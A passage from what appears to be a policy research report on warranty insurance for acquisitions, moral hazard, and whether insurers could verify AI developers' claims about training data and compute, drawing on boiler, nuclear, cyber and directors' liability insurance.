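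Insurers would probably charge an AI developer more because its industry spends heavily on research and a little less because the industry has strong growth prospects. Neither adjustment would depend on whether the developer's own statements were true.

### What insurers have paid for

More recent figures come from companies that sell or arrange the insurance. Brokers such as Aon, Marsh and WTW gain when buyers believe that insurers pay claims. The figures are still useful, but nobody outside these companies can check them, and they overlap. A payment on a policy that Marsh arranged and Euclid underwrote could appear in both companies' totals.

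Aon's *2026 Global Transaction Solutions Claims Study Highlights* (2026) reports that its North American clients recovered more than $440 million from warranty insurance in 2025, a record. The median payment was over $8.2 million, up from $5.5 million in 2024. Marsh's North American clients received more than $412 million, 39 per cent more than the year before, according to *Marsh Report Highlights Rising Transactional Risk Claims Activity in 2025* (2026). WTW (Spinelli, *2026 RWI Claims Report*, 2026) and Euclid Transactional (2026) also published figures.

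| Source | Amount paid | Size of payments | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aon, North America | Over $440m in 2025 | Median over $8.2m | About 18% of policies from 2019 to 2023 |
| Marsh, North America | Over $412m in 2025 | Five payments above $20m | 289 new claims |
| Spinelli (WTW), North America | Over $150m in 2025 | Average about $7.3m | Not given |
| Euclid Transactional, worldwide | Over $314m in a year | 44 payments, averaging about $7.1m | Not given |

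Aon expects the share of policies with a claim to stay within its historic range of 16 to 20 per cent, although the share for its own 2023 and 2024 policies is on course to exceed 20. Other regions may have lower rates. Claims Magazine's *HWF Partners research points to record-breaking year for W&I in EMEA* (2026) reports a rate of 12.46 per cent for 18,563 policies outside North America, from a survey of 24 insurers by the broker HWF Partners.

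Claims rose 34 per cent worldwide in 2025, to 665 claims from 386 deals, but fell 9 per cent in North America, according to Marsh's report. Press accounts appear to disagree because Claims Journal reported the North American figure and other outlets reported the worldwide one. The two figures are consistent, since North American claims fell from about 318 to 289 while those elsewhere roughly doubled, from about 180 to 376. Marsh's own announcement in March also described a slight dip in North America and increases in the UK, Europe and Asia.

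A few very large losses account for much of the money insurers pay out. Among Marsh's clients worldwide, payments under $1 million made up about 49 per cent of all payments but only 3 per cent of the total paid, while those above $20 million made up less than 8 per cent of payments and 43 per cent of the total. At Euclid, payments of $20 million or more accounted for over 45 per cent of the total paid.

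The large losses mostly come from inaccurate accounts. Aon's study gives their share of the money paid on policies since 2019 as 38 per cent in the main text and 40 per cent in a summary box. The lower figure is probably correct, since Aon repeats it in its highlights and press release. Marsh puts the share at 52 per cent of worldwide payments in 2025. Sellers most often recorded revenue wrongly, for instance by counting it before they had earned it.

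Errors in accounts are expensive because buyers pay a multiple of earnings. Aon (2026) attributes 68 per cent of the amount paid in 2025 to losses calculated from such multiples. Recamara, in *W&I claims hit $650 million as financial statement breaches drive severity surge*, puts the share at almost two-thirds for Marsh's North American clients. Buyers also make many claims about tax, but these accounted for only about 1 per cent of Marsh's worldwide payments.

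A warranty premium largely reflects the risk of accounting mistakes. Two AI developers with similar accounts might therefore pay almost the same premium, even if they had very different records of where their training data came from.

### The rise in intellectual property losses

Intellectual property is the existing category closest to data provenance. Aon found that its share of losses rose from 5 per cent on policies placed since 2019 to more than 10 per cent in a single year (11 per cent in Aon's highlights).

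Aon's press release describes the change differently, as a rise from about 5 per cent of losses between 2019 and 2024 to roughly 10 per cent in 2025. If the study's wording is right, the jump in 2025 was much larger than the press release implies, because a share that covers several years can double only if the newest year is far above the average. Suppose, for illustration, that Aon's clients had recovered $1 billion on these policies before 2025, of which 5 per cent, or $50 million, was for intellectual property. Adding 2025's $440 million brings the total to $1.44 billion, and 11 per cent of that is $158 million. About $108 million of the intellectual property payments would then have come in 2025, or about a quarter of that year's total.

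A few large cases could produce a jump like this, and Aon found no single cause. Disputes over licence fees and royalties made up 32 per cent of the losses, and some of these disputes involved companies that had underpaid for ordinary commercial software. Patent lawsuits came next, followed by problems with privacy and computer security. Aon also mentions allegations of copyright infringement in pharmaceuticals, retail and manufacturing.

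In most of these disputes, someone outside the company had a right to enforce and a reason to look for violations. Authors are in a similar position if they can find out that a developer used their books without permission. Nobody has a comparable right over a developer's compute total, and understating it doesn't leave any invoice unpaid.

Insurers had set most of the premiums on these policies years earlier, so the premiums did not obviously reflect the coming jump. Spinelli reports that insurers increasingly worry that prices have not kept up with the size of losses in general.

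### How false statements come to light

Buyers are now finding problems later. In Aon's 2020 study, which DeMartini and colleagues summarise, 63 per cent of claims arrived within a year of closing, but in the 2026 study 51 per cent arrived after more than a year. At the insurer Tokio Marine HCC, claims made more than three years into a policy rose from under 10 per cent of the total to around 20 per cent in 2023 and 2024 (*TMHCC TRI Claims Report 2025*). Marsh's figure for 2025 is only 9 per cent, so the trend may be weaker elsewhere.

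Tokio Marine HCC thinks buyers and brokers have become more familiar with the policies and that regulators are paying closer attention. If so, d has risen for reasons unrelated to sellers' honesty, and some falsehoods in older deals probably went undiscovered until the cover had expired.

Later discoveries depend more on outsiders and less on the new owner's first audit. In Aon's 2020 study, nearly 60 per cent of the claims that buyers made more than a year after closing arose from third-party lawsuits or tax audits, and only about 18 per cent arose from errors in accounts.

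In one Tokio Marine HCC case, a whistleblower alleged that an environmental clean-up company had done improper work under a US government contract. A government agency investigated for several years and concluded that the company had broken the contract. The company's new owner settled for more than $2 million, and the insurer paid about $3.5 million including legal costs. Without the whistleblower, the seller's statements about complying with the law might well have been accepted as true.

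HWF Partners estimates that 52.44 per cent of claims outside North America arose from seller fraud, non-disclosure or third-party claims. It describes these as risks that no investigation before the purchase could have caught. This conclusion suits HWF as a broker, and better questions would surely have uncovered some of the non-disclosure. But if HWF is even half right, insurers could not have adjusted the premium for many of the falsehoods they later paid for, because nobody on the buyer's side had any sign of them.

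A claim is also only an allegation. DeMartini and colleagues report that a quarter or less of claims lead to a payment. In HWF's survey, insurers paid 48.51 per cent of closed claims. A rejected claim does not prove that the seller told the truth, since the loss may have been smaller than the retention. Buyers and insurers usually negotiate, so a payment may not establish that the seller's statement was false either. According to an Aon survey of insurers that Recamara cites, only about 1 per cent of claims go to arbitration or court.

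Another of Tokio Marine HCC's cases shows how unclear the result can be. The buyer of a refrigerated transport company said that the accounts had understated payments to subcontractors, inflating the earnings the buyer had used to set its price. The insurer hired forensic accountants, who found that the company had recorded the missing costs in the following year, so earnings were too high in one year and too low in the next. The insurer and the buyer disagreed about how much this mattered and compromised on A$6.5 million.

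## Does warranty insurance make buyers and sellers less careful?

A seller usually does not have to pay for a false statement that a warranty policy covers. In Griffith's view, this removes the buyer's main reason to believe the seller. Griffith cites the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 remark that the right to be sued lets someone make a commitment. Without that liability, a seller has less reason to search its files, and a sensible buyer has less reason to trust what it finds in the data room. The buyer should then offer less or walk away, which is the problem representations exist to solve.

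Yet buyers do not seem to be abandoning insured deals. Griffith attributes this to the broad cover insurers offer, especially for losses calculated as a multiple of earnings. A buyer who expects the insurer to cover the whole loss doesn't need to believe the seller. Customers and regulators might have taken some reassurance from the seller's liability, but the insurance gives them none.

### How much the seller still has at stake

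The 544 purchase agreements that Griffith compared show how far the seller's share of the risk has fallen.

| | Insured deals | Uninsured deals |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a seller indemnity | 83% | 82% |
| Median indemnity, as a share of the price | 1% | 10% |
| Indemnities with an escrow | 78% | 46% |
| Median escrow, as a share of the price | 1% | 6% |
| Median loss before the seller pays, as a share of the indemnity | 50% | 19% |

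Sellers in insured deals were as likely as other sellers to give an indemnity, but most gave one only large enough to cover the policy's retention, which was then about 1 per cent of the price. The buyer typically bore the first half of the retention. The seller of a $500 million company therefore stood to lose about $2.5 million, compared with up to $50 million under a traditional indemnity.

Retentions had been about 2 per cent a few years earlier, with the buyer and seller bearing 1 per cent each. Lockton estimates that they have since fallen to roughly half a per cent, and many sellers now bear none of the retention. In 2018 the survey's respondents estimated that about a third of policies were for deals without any seller indemnity. Lockton's figure for 2024 and 2025 was 65 per cent. The two shares cover different groups of deals, but the change is large.

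In a summary of the research, Griffith doubted that warranty insurance would survive a downturn in the market. If insurers covered less, buyers might find again that they could not trust sellers who had nothing at stake. North American premiums rose in 2025 and warranty insurance is still widely used, but one year of higher prices is a mild test.

### Did anyone become less careful?

There is much less evidence about how people behave than about contract terms. Griffith reports that, in the respondents' experience, insurance often makes due diligence laxer. But of the six respondents quoted in support, only one, an insurer, plainly said that buyers do less of it. A private equity manager thought sellers took less care over their disclosure schedules. The other four described quicker or softer bargaining over the representations, and one of them added that buyers and sellers were still thorough.

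Griffith also looked for carelessness in the contracts, expecting that buyers who did less work would settle for shorter representations. Representations made up 24 per cent of the words in insured agreements and 22 per cent in uninsured ones, and the insured agreements were slightly longer overall. This is weak evidence of care, because a seller who will not have to pay has little reason to argue for shorter representations. In Cable's *Comment on Griffith's Deal Insurance* (2020), several people in the industry say that sellers give broader representations when a policy is in place.

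Another test was how often sellers limited a representation to what they knew. Across seven standard representations, they did so 71 per cent of the time in insured deals and 66 per cent in uninsured ones. Griffith did not consider this difference strong evidence of carelessness. For representations about intellectual property, the figures were 89 and 76 per cent, a gap that would matter to the buyer of an AI developer with doubtful training data.

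None of these comparisons can show what insurance caused, because the insured companies may have differed from the others in many other ways. Only public companies have to file their purchase agreements, so the sample also largely misses private equity buyers, who take out most of the policies.

Later research on indemnities from sellers, rather than insurance, has found signs that buyers are less careful when someone else bears the risk. Albrecht (2025), in *Mitigating Acquisition Risk*, found that buyers with an indemnity had shorter post-contract periods on average and were more likely to write down goodwill later, which usually means admitting they overpaid. Albrecht infers that these buyers relied on the indemnity instead of doing some due diligence. But buyers may demand indemnities from companies they already consider risky, which could explain some of the write-downs.

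If Albrecht is right, replacing an indemnity with insurance won't necessarily make the buyer more careless than it already was. The seller's incentives change more, because an indemnity gives the seller a reason to be careful.

### Losing cover by looking, or by not looking

Insurers exclude problems the buyer has found and may exclude subjects the buyer hasn't investigated adequately, so a buyer can lose cover either way. Griffith calls this a Catch-22 and suggests that the buyer's best strategy may be an investigation that satisfies the insurer without finding anything new.

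Suppose the buyer of the $500 million company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden problem that would cost it $20 million. A specialist could find the problem, if it exists, for $300,000. Otherwise the problem would come to light after closing, and the insurer would pay everything above a retention of $2.5 million. The table shows what the buyer gains by finding the problem before the policy begins.

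| | No cover | Insured |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer can still negotiate the price | $20m | $2.5m |
| Price is fixed and the buyer is committed | $0 | −$17.5m |

If the buyer has no insurance and can still negotiate the price, the specialist's work is worth 10 per cent of $20 million, or $2 million, so the buyer should pay for it. With insurance, the work is worth only $250,000, which is less than the fee. If the price is also fixed, finding the problem hurts the buyer, who loses $17.5 million of cover and gets no discount.

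This is why auctions are a particular worry. In an exclusive negotiation, the parties usually settle the price at the end of the buyer's investigation, but bidders in an auction may have to name a price before investigating. A prominent deal lawyer told Griffith that incentives "can get screwy" in that situation. A bidder who can still walk away has more reason to investigate than the bottom row of the table suggests, but it may not want to give up the deal after winning the auction.

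Insurance is also most useful commercially in auctions, because it lets a bidder offer to buy without asking the seller for an indemnity. Some sellers arrange a policy in advance for whoever wins. So insurance is probably common in the deals where buyers have the least reason to investigate.

Insurance can also weaken the contract. One insurer told Griffith that the parties sometimes leave out representations that no insurer will cover, so that the contract matches the policy. The seller then has no reason to look for exceptions to those representations. If insurers refused to cover statements about training data, a buyer that followed this practice would know less about the data than if it had not sought insurance.

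### What keeps buyers careful

Buyers do have other reasons to investigate, most importantly that they want to pay the right price. Griffith accepts that this may drive due diligence at least as much as the wish to keep insurance cover. But the insurer is then relying on the buyer to get the price right, even though the buyer is counting on insurance in case the price is wrong.

An underwriter told Griffith that insurers are wary of deals in which the buyer mainly wants a company's proprietary technology, because such a buyer may ignore problems in the rest of the business and leave them to the insurer. A company that buys an AI developer for its model could easily fit this description.

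Cable, a law professor who responded to Griffith after interviewing 18 people in the field, is less worried. The buyer still bears losses below the retention and above the limit. At closing it signs a declaration that it knows of no claims, and if a problem emerges, the insurer will question it closely about what it knew. The buyer also has to run the company afterwards, so it needs to understand the business. These are good reasons not to skip an investigation altogether, but weaker reasons to pay for extra work that might find an expensive problem within the policy's limit.

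Cable also stresses law firms' reputations. Underwriters approve a deal more quickly when a prominent firm has investigated the company, and a firm that became known for careless work on insured deals would lose that advantage. Firms' incentive to be careful depends largely on reputation, because insurers sign letters agreeing not to sue the buyer's advisers over their reports.

The interviews give mixed evidence. One insurance professional compared due diligence to "a game of chicken", because buyers are tempted to do less of it. Three said that some law firms now prefer to write short "red flag" reports instead of full ones, and one of them blamed the rule that excludes known problems. But two interviewees said that lawyers were doing more due diligence, because insurers rely so heavily on the written report. Eleven of the 18 interviewees were brokers or underwriters, who benefit from the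 product having a good reputation, so their admissions of problems are perhaps stronger evidence than their reassurances.

The insurer's review can make up for only some of what a buyer neglects. According to Cable, the underwriting fee is only $25,000 to $50,000, and many underwriters have too few staff to investigate a large company themselves. Some are intermediaries who earn fees for arranging policies while larger insurers supply the capital, so they do not bear the full cost of a bad decision either.

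Exclusions for poor due diligence also depend on the market. As competition among insurers increased, buyers could negotiate away many of the restrictions that insurers placed on representations, according to JD Supra's *Representation and Warranty Insurance*. A buyer who can do that risks less by investigating less thoroughly.

### What still deters the seller

Suppose a false statement adds $40 million to the price of the $500 million company, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone discovers it in time. Lying then pays unless the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

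0.2 × F > $40 million

so the penalty F must be more than $200 million.

| Seller's liability | Most the seller can owe | Expected penalty at 20% | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity of 10% of the price | $50m | $10m | Over 80% |
| Indemnity of 1%, with the buyer bearing the first half | $2.5m | $0.5m | Impossible |
| No indemnity | $0 | $0 | Impossible |

Even the traditional indemnity falls far short. In practice it does slightly worse than the table shows, because it only repays the buyer's loss. If that loss is $40 million, the seller gives back what it gained if it is caught and keeps it otherwise.

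Griffith's argument is therefore most convincing for statements the buyer is almost certain to check, such as statements about the accounts. When discovery is nearly certain, legal costs and a damaged reputation can be enough to make lying not worth the risk, and removing the indemnity makes a real difference. For a statement about past training runs, which a buyer might never be able to check, insurance removes a deterrent that was already weak.

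Some deterrents remain when insurance replaces the seller's indemnity. The buyer can usually still cancel the deal if it discovers a falsehood before closing. Some of Cable's interviewees thought that private equity funds protect their reputation with insurers because they sell many companies. The founders of an AI developer may sell only one, so they may have less reason to protect theirs.

Sellers also remain liable for fraud, but a penalty is less likely because someone has to prove that the false statement was deliberate. If the insurer could prove fraud in half of the cases that came to light, the chance of a penalty would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter the seller. Damages of $40 million would be a tenth of that. Executives who commit fraud may also face prosecution, which could well frighten them more than a claim for damages.

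Fraud liability does little about sellers who avoid finding out whether their statements are true. Suppose the founders of an AI developer have never asked where their engineers got the books in the training data. If they ask and learn that the books came from a pirate library, they have to disclose it, and the price may fall by $40 million. If they don't ask, they can sign a statement that the data contains no pirated books and honestly believe it. With a traditional indemnity, that false statement could cost them up to $50 million. In an insured deal with no indemnity, they would owe nothing.

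## When have insurers in other industries inspected what they insured?

An insurer that must pay if a statement is false has a reason to check it. Warranty insurers mostly leave the checking to the buyer. Some other insurers have sent their own engineers to inspect what they covered, though legal scholars disagree about how common such inspections are and how much they help.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

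The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can make people behave more safely, sometimes more effectively than governments can. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they explain that after a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss the customer avoids. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

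Insurers can also shut people out of an activity by refusing cover. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, gives the example of home buyers, most of whom need a mortgage and cannot get one without insuring the house.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers usually do no more than limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. One of their arguments, as Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is that if an insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. Trout is more optimistic than Abraham and Schwarcz. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

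Much of the dispute is about what to compare insurance with. Suppose an uninsured factory has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fire each year. Insurance makes the owner careless and raises the chance to 3 per cent. The insurer then demands sprinklers, which lower it to 2.5 per cent. The insurer has prevented some fires, but the factory is still more dangerous than it was without insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers can reduce risk below the uninsured level, while Abraham and Schwarcz think they rarely do.

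Research on car insurance is mixed. Trout cites one study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, and another that found strong evidence that insurance made drivers less careful.

An insurer could verify a claim without settling this dispute, because it would only need to examine the facts and act on what it found. Insurers of boilers and nuclear plants inspected them closely. Cyber insurers mostly asked questions, and insurers of company directors rarely monitored them.

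### Steam boilers

Boiler inspection is older than boiler insurance. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, a public meeting led to the founding of an association in Manchester that inspected boilers but did not pay for losses. In 1859 another English company combined inspection with insurance, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. This history comes from Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries that marked the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance.

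By then, the insurers were spending about half of their premium income on inspection. In the $500 million purchase, by contrast, the warranty insurer's underwriting fee would be at most about 3 per cent of the premium.

In 1915 the boiler inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. They found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Over ten years they recorded almost 1.7 million defects, about 11 per cent of them dangerous.

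Fitch says that inspection reduced losses relative to premiums, and warns that an insurer that spent less on inspection risked a much larger rise in losses. This is plausible, but Fitch does not compare the insured boilers with similar uninsured ones. The closest comparison is with railway locomotives, which were mostly uninsured and often exploded. Their explosions declined after the federal government began regulating their design and inspection. The boiler record is therefore better evidence for inspection than for insurance, because government inspectors can also find defects such as cracked plates.

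Insurers still inspect boilers in some places. In Ontario, an owner can renew a boiler's certificate only after a periodic inspection, according to TSSA, the province's technical safety regulator. The insurer must upload its report within 30 days, and the regulator must be told of any unacceptable condition. Because of these reporting rules, the insurer's inspection gives the public some protection, unlike a warranty insurer's private review.

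### Nuclear power

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry it and provided government support for losses beyond what it covered. Insurers pooled their money in a joint body, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory insurance.

According to Trout, this insurer employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the plants and gives each site a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings correlate with reports by the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and with a separate safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This is fairly good evidence that the inspectors are measuring real differences between plants.

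But American Nuclear Insurers was already covering the industry when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Trout concedes that this supports the sceptics' case, although nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurer.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators saw that one careless company could ruin the reputation of them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. They also founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the mutual, which uses the institute's inspections when it sets premiums.

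The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can also turn to the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke licences. It once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the commission.

Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. The government was supervising the same plants, so it is hard to say how much credit insurers deserve.

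A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of operating a reactor. The latest government report at the time had put the figure at one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

These premiums were more informative than a warranty premium. An operator can hardly hide a damaged reactor core, so the premiums mainly reflected how often accidents happen and what they cost, rather than the chance that an accident would be discovered.

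### Cyber insurance

Insurance against computer break-ins grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Residents began to sue, and insurers offered to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward customers for using them.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that most cyber insurers sent their customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems. Insurers asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Even an honest "yes" could mislead, because the company might have forgotten to protect some old accounts. Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique of regulation by insurance.

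Insurers could not measure security well, so most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent money on better security saved little or nothing on premiums. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two scholars, adds that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. An insurer that insisted on thorough tests could lose business to one that didn't.

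An insurer may try to cancel a policy if it concludes that the customer gave a false answer. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers had investigated after a ransomware attack and alleged that the company used the authentication only for its firewall and not for its servers. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy.

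Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers check so late because investigating every applicant is expensive. Insurers accept most answers and look closely only at customers who make a claim. Those customers lose their cover if they gave a false answer, which should make applicants more honest.

Checking customers' answers only after they make a claim can be a sensible way to deter lies, but it leaves most of them undiscovered. Suppose 200 of an insurer's customers wrongly say that they use multi-factor authentication everywhere, and 5 per cent of them suffer an attack in a given year. The insurer investigates those ten customers' answers. The other 190 false answers go unchecked, and anyone who took those policies as proof of good security would be mistaken.

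Warranty insurance lacks even this deterrent, because the seller is not the policyholder. An AI developer that bought its own liability insurance would be the policyholder, like the manufacturer that Travelers sued, and could lose its cover if it gave the insurer a false answer.

Insurers sometimes make the facts harder to establish. The lawyers they provide after an attack may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, since a plaintiff could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers therefore don't always know from their own claims which safeguards were in place. Trout, who disagrees with them about much else, also considers this kind of legal manoeuvring the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail.

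Trout's main reply is that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud providers, and they now agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Moreira Tomei and colleagues are also hopeful. They describe cyber insurance as a precedent for AI because insurers can charge insecure customers more or turn them away.

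Cyber insurance has also been profitable. In 2017 insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their cyber premiums, despite the NotPetya cyberattack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. But neither side takes this as proof that insurers know which customers are secure. Schwarcz and Wolff say that crude measures such as company size may be enough to keep insurers solvent, and Trout grants that good overall results are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer.

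Cyber insurers' losses jumped around 2020, and insurers then doubled or tripled many premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home connections. Schwarcz and Wolff blame insurers' poor understanding of ransomware, and they date the surge to 2019 and 2020. If losses did start rising in 2019, the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation.

Schwarcz and Wolff are more convincing about the first two decades of cyber insurance, when insurers had little idea whether customers' answers were true. But continuous scanning is a real change, and it became possible because insurers gained access to customers' systems.

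### Directors' liability

Directors' liability insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. These lawsuits often allege that executives misled investors, so this is the closest of the four cases to insuring a developer's statements about AI training.

In 2006 Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that directors' liability insurers rarely monitored the companies they covered. Trout summarises their work as showing that the insurers often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

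An inspector can test a safety valve, but false accounts may look exactly like accurate ones until somebody investigates. The executives an insurer would have to monitor also help choose the company's insurer, and they are unlikely to favour an intrusive one.

Insurance for employers against discrimination lawsuits has a similar weakness. Research that Trout cites found that insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and gave less attention to making the workplace fair. An insurer might likewise advise an AI developer to describe its training data vaguely, which would reduce the risk of a false statement but tell outsiders less.

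### What separates the cases

The four industries differ in several ways that could explain why some insurers inspected and others did not.

| | Boilers | Nuclear plants | Cyber | Directors' liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses visible and traceable | Usually | Yes | Often not | Often only after a lawsuit |
| Insurer can observe the safety measure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Few, large policyholders | No | Yes | No | No |
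| Specialist or mutual insurer | At first | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Little price competition | At first | Yes | No | No |
| What insurers did | Inspected | Inspected and rated | Mostly sent questionnaires | Rarely monitored |

Nuclear power meets every condition, so it cannot show which ones matter most. Boiler insurance is a more useful case because insurers inspected even though the usual cover was only about $5,000 per boiler until shortly before Fitch wrote, and thirteen companies were competing for the business by then. This suggests that visible losses and observable safety measures matter more than large customers or a lack of competition, although four cases are too few to be sure.

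Boiler owners also wanted the inspections because, as Fitch points out, a manufacturer would rather prevent an explosion than be compensated for one. A company with something to hide doesn't want to be inspected, so an insurer checking for false statements should expect less cooperation than the boiler inspectors got.

Large policies do seem to get closer attention. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share, because an inspection costs less relative to the money at stake. The warranty policy in the $500 million purchase, with its $50 million limit, would be below that threshold.

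Specialist insurers can build expertise, and even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that such insurers can reduce losses. Mutuals have a further advantage because their policyholders own the insurer and share the benefit when they prevent a loss. These policyholders also know their industry well and can put pressure on careless members.

The law can encourage or discourage inspection too. In the 1910s, American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, so employers and their insurers gained little by hiding evidence of carelessness. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout, though better technology contributed to that decline. But courts can sometimes hold insurers liable for safety work they do badly, which gives them a reason not to offer any.

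An insurer that cannot observe a risk may also refuse to cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal".

### When insurance could make companies more careful

Trout tries to explain why insurance makes some industries safer and others more dangerous. The explanation starts from a simple sum:

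net effect on care = care gained from the insurer's efforts − care lost to moral hazard

The first question is whether companies were taking too little care before they bought insurance. If they already had every reason to be careful, an insurer could hardly make them more so. The second question is whether the insurer is likely to make enough effort, which depends on conditions like those in the table above.

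Most of Trout's catalogue concerns the first step. It lists reasons a company may be too careless and what an insurer might do about each.

| Why a company takes too little care | What an insurer might do |
|---|---|
| It could not pay for a disaster and would go bankrupt instead | Charge for the expected loss in advance |
| Rivals would benefit from its safety research without paying | Fund research for the whole industry |
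| Customers cannot tell whether its product is safe | Check the product and put money behind the result |
| One company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | Make companies meet a common standard |
| It is short of money and saves on safety to survive | Refuse cover below a minimum standard |
| It expects the government to rescue it | Take on some of the losses that the government would otherwise bear |
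| Its leaders are overconfident or ignore rare disasters | Estimate the risk and charge for it |
| Its managers will have moved on before a disaster happens | Turn a distant loss into a premium they must pay now |

Some of these remedies work only if the law requires companies to buy insurance. A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster, for example, has little reason to pay for cover that mostly protects the disaster's victims.

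Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. People who live near a chemical plant, for example, can't influence it by refusing to buy a dangerous product, as customers can. Research on pollution insurance broadly fits this expectation. Insurance seems to reduce disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it seems to do little about small, frequent pollution, or even to make it worse.

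Trout thinks frontier AI developers have many of the weaknesses in the catalogue, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. But Trout also thinks ordinary insurance would change little, and favours compulsory cover for specific catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers. Data on AI incidents are scarce, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and most insurers lack the technical staff to examine a model. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer the government to require companies to report incidents and carry out tests.

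Trout answers that insurers can learn about AI systems more cheaply than they learned about reactors, because they can attack a live system and see how it fails. Such tests are useful for learning how a model behaves now, but they help much less with verifying claims about the past, such as how much computing went into training.

The catalogue has the same limitation. Nearly all of it concerns harm, which an insurer can often reduce without checking whether a company's claims about itself are true. For example, an insurer could require better security at every AI developer without asking any of them for a training log. The exception is when customers cannot tell whether a product is safe. The insurer then has to check whether it is, and outsiders have some reason to believe the result because the insurer will lose money if it is wrong.

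## What do buyers and insurers do about AI claims today?

Buyers of AI companies increasingly want specific statements about models and data in the purchase contract, while many insurers are becoming less willing to cover them. A lot of money depends on these statements. According to 451 Research figures reported by CFO Dive, there were more than 600 AI-focused acquisitions in the United States in 2025, up from 489 the year before. The 2025 deals were worth $107.9 billion.

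### What sellers state about their AI

Ordinary representations already cover some AI problems. A seller that says it infringes nobody's copyright is also making a claim about its training data, even if the contract never mentions AI. LexisNexis' *Artificial intelligence (AI) considerations in acquisition agreements* partly attributes the lack of AI-specific provisions in the agreements it surveyed to this overlap.

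A general statement about copyright is a poor way to find out where data came from. A developer that copied books without permission may believe the copying was lawful, and the courts may take years to decide. A single server log could disprove a factual statement such as "We downloaded no books from pirate libraries."

Lawyers are now writing more representations of this specific kind. *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that the law firm Wachtell sees a trend towards them. Torys' *Considerations for representations and warranties in transaction documents* (2025) suggests they may be most common where AI is critical to part of the company's business. Rachel Miller's *How the Current AI Investment Boom Is Reshaping Commercial Contracts* (2026) reports that they are also spreading beyond acquisitions to ordinary commercial contracts.

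Nobody seems to have published a good count of AI representations. Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* (2024) found 73 clauses that mentioned artificial intelligence in purchase contracts filed publicly by late July 2024, compared with a total in the mid-50s in each of the three previous years. One contract can contain several such clauses, and some may not concern training. The American Bar Association's study of 139 purchases from 2024 and early 2025 is a natural place to look for a newer figure, but AI is not among the added topics its chairs list in Pearlman and Paterno's *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study*.

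The table gives examples of what an AI developer might state and what a buyer could ask to see. The wording is illustrative.

| Subject | Seller's statement | Evidence the buyer can request | What the buyer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rights | We had the right to use all our training data | Licences, a list of datasets, records of web scraping | The list is complete |
| Model ownership | We own the model and its parameters | Contracts with staff, licences for any outside model or code | Nobody used other models or code without recording it |
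| Compliance | We have obeyed AI and privacy laws | Regulators' letters, official filings, legal advice | The facts in the filings are correct |
| Testing | We tested the model as our policies require | Test plans, results and logs | No worse result is missing |

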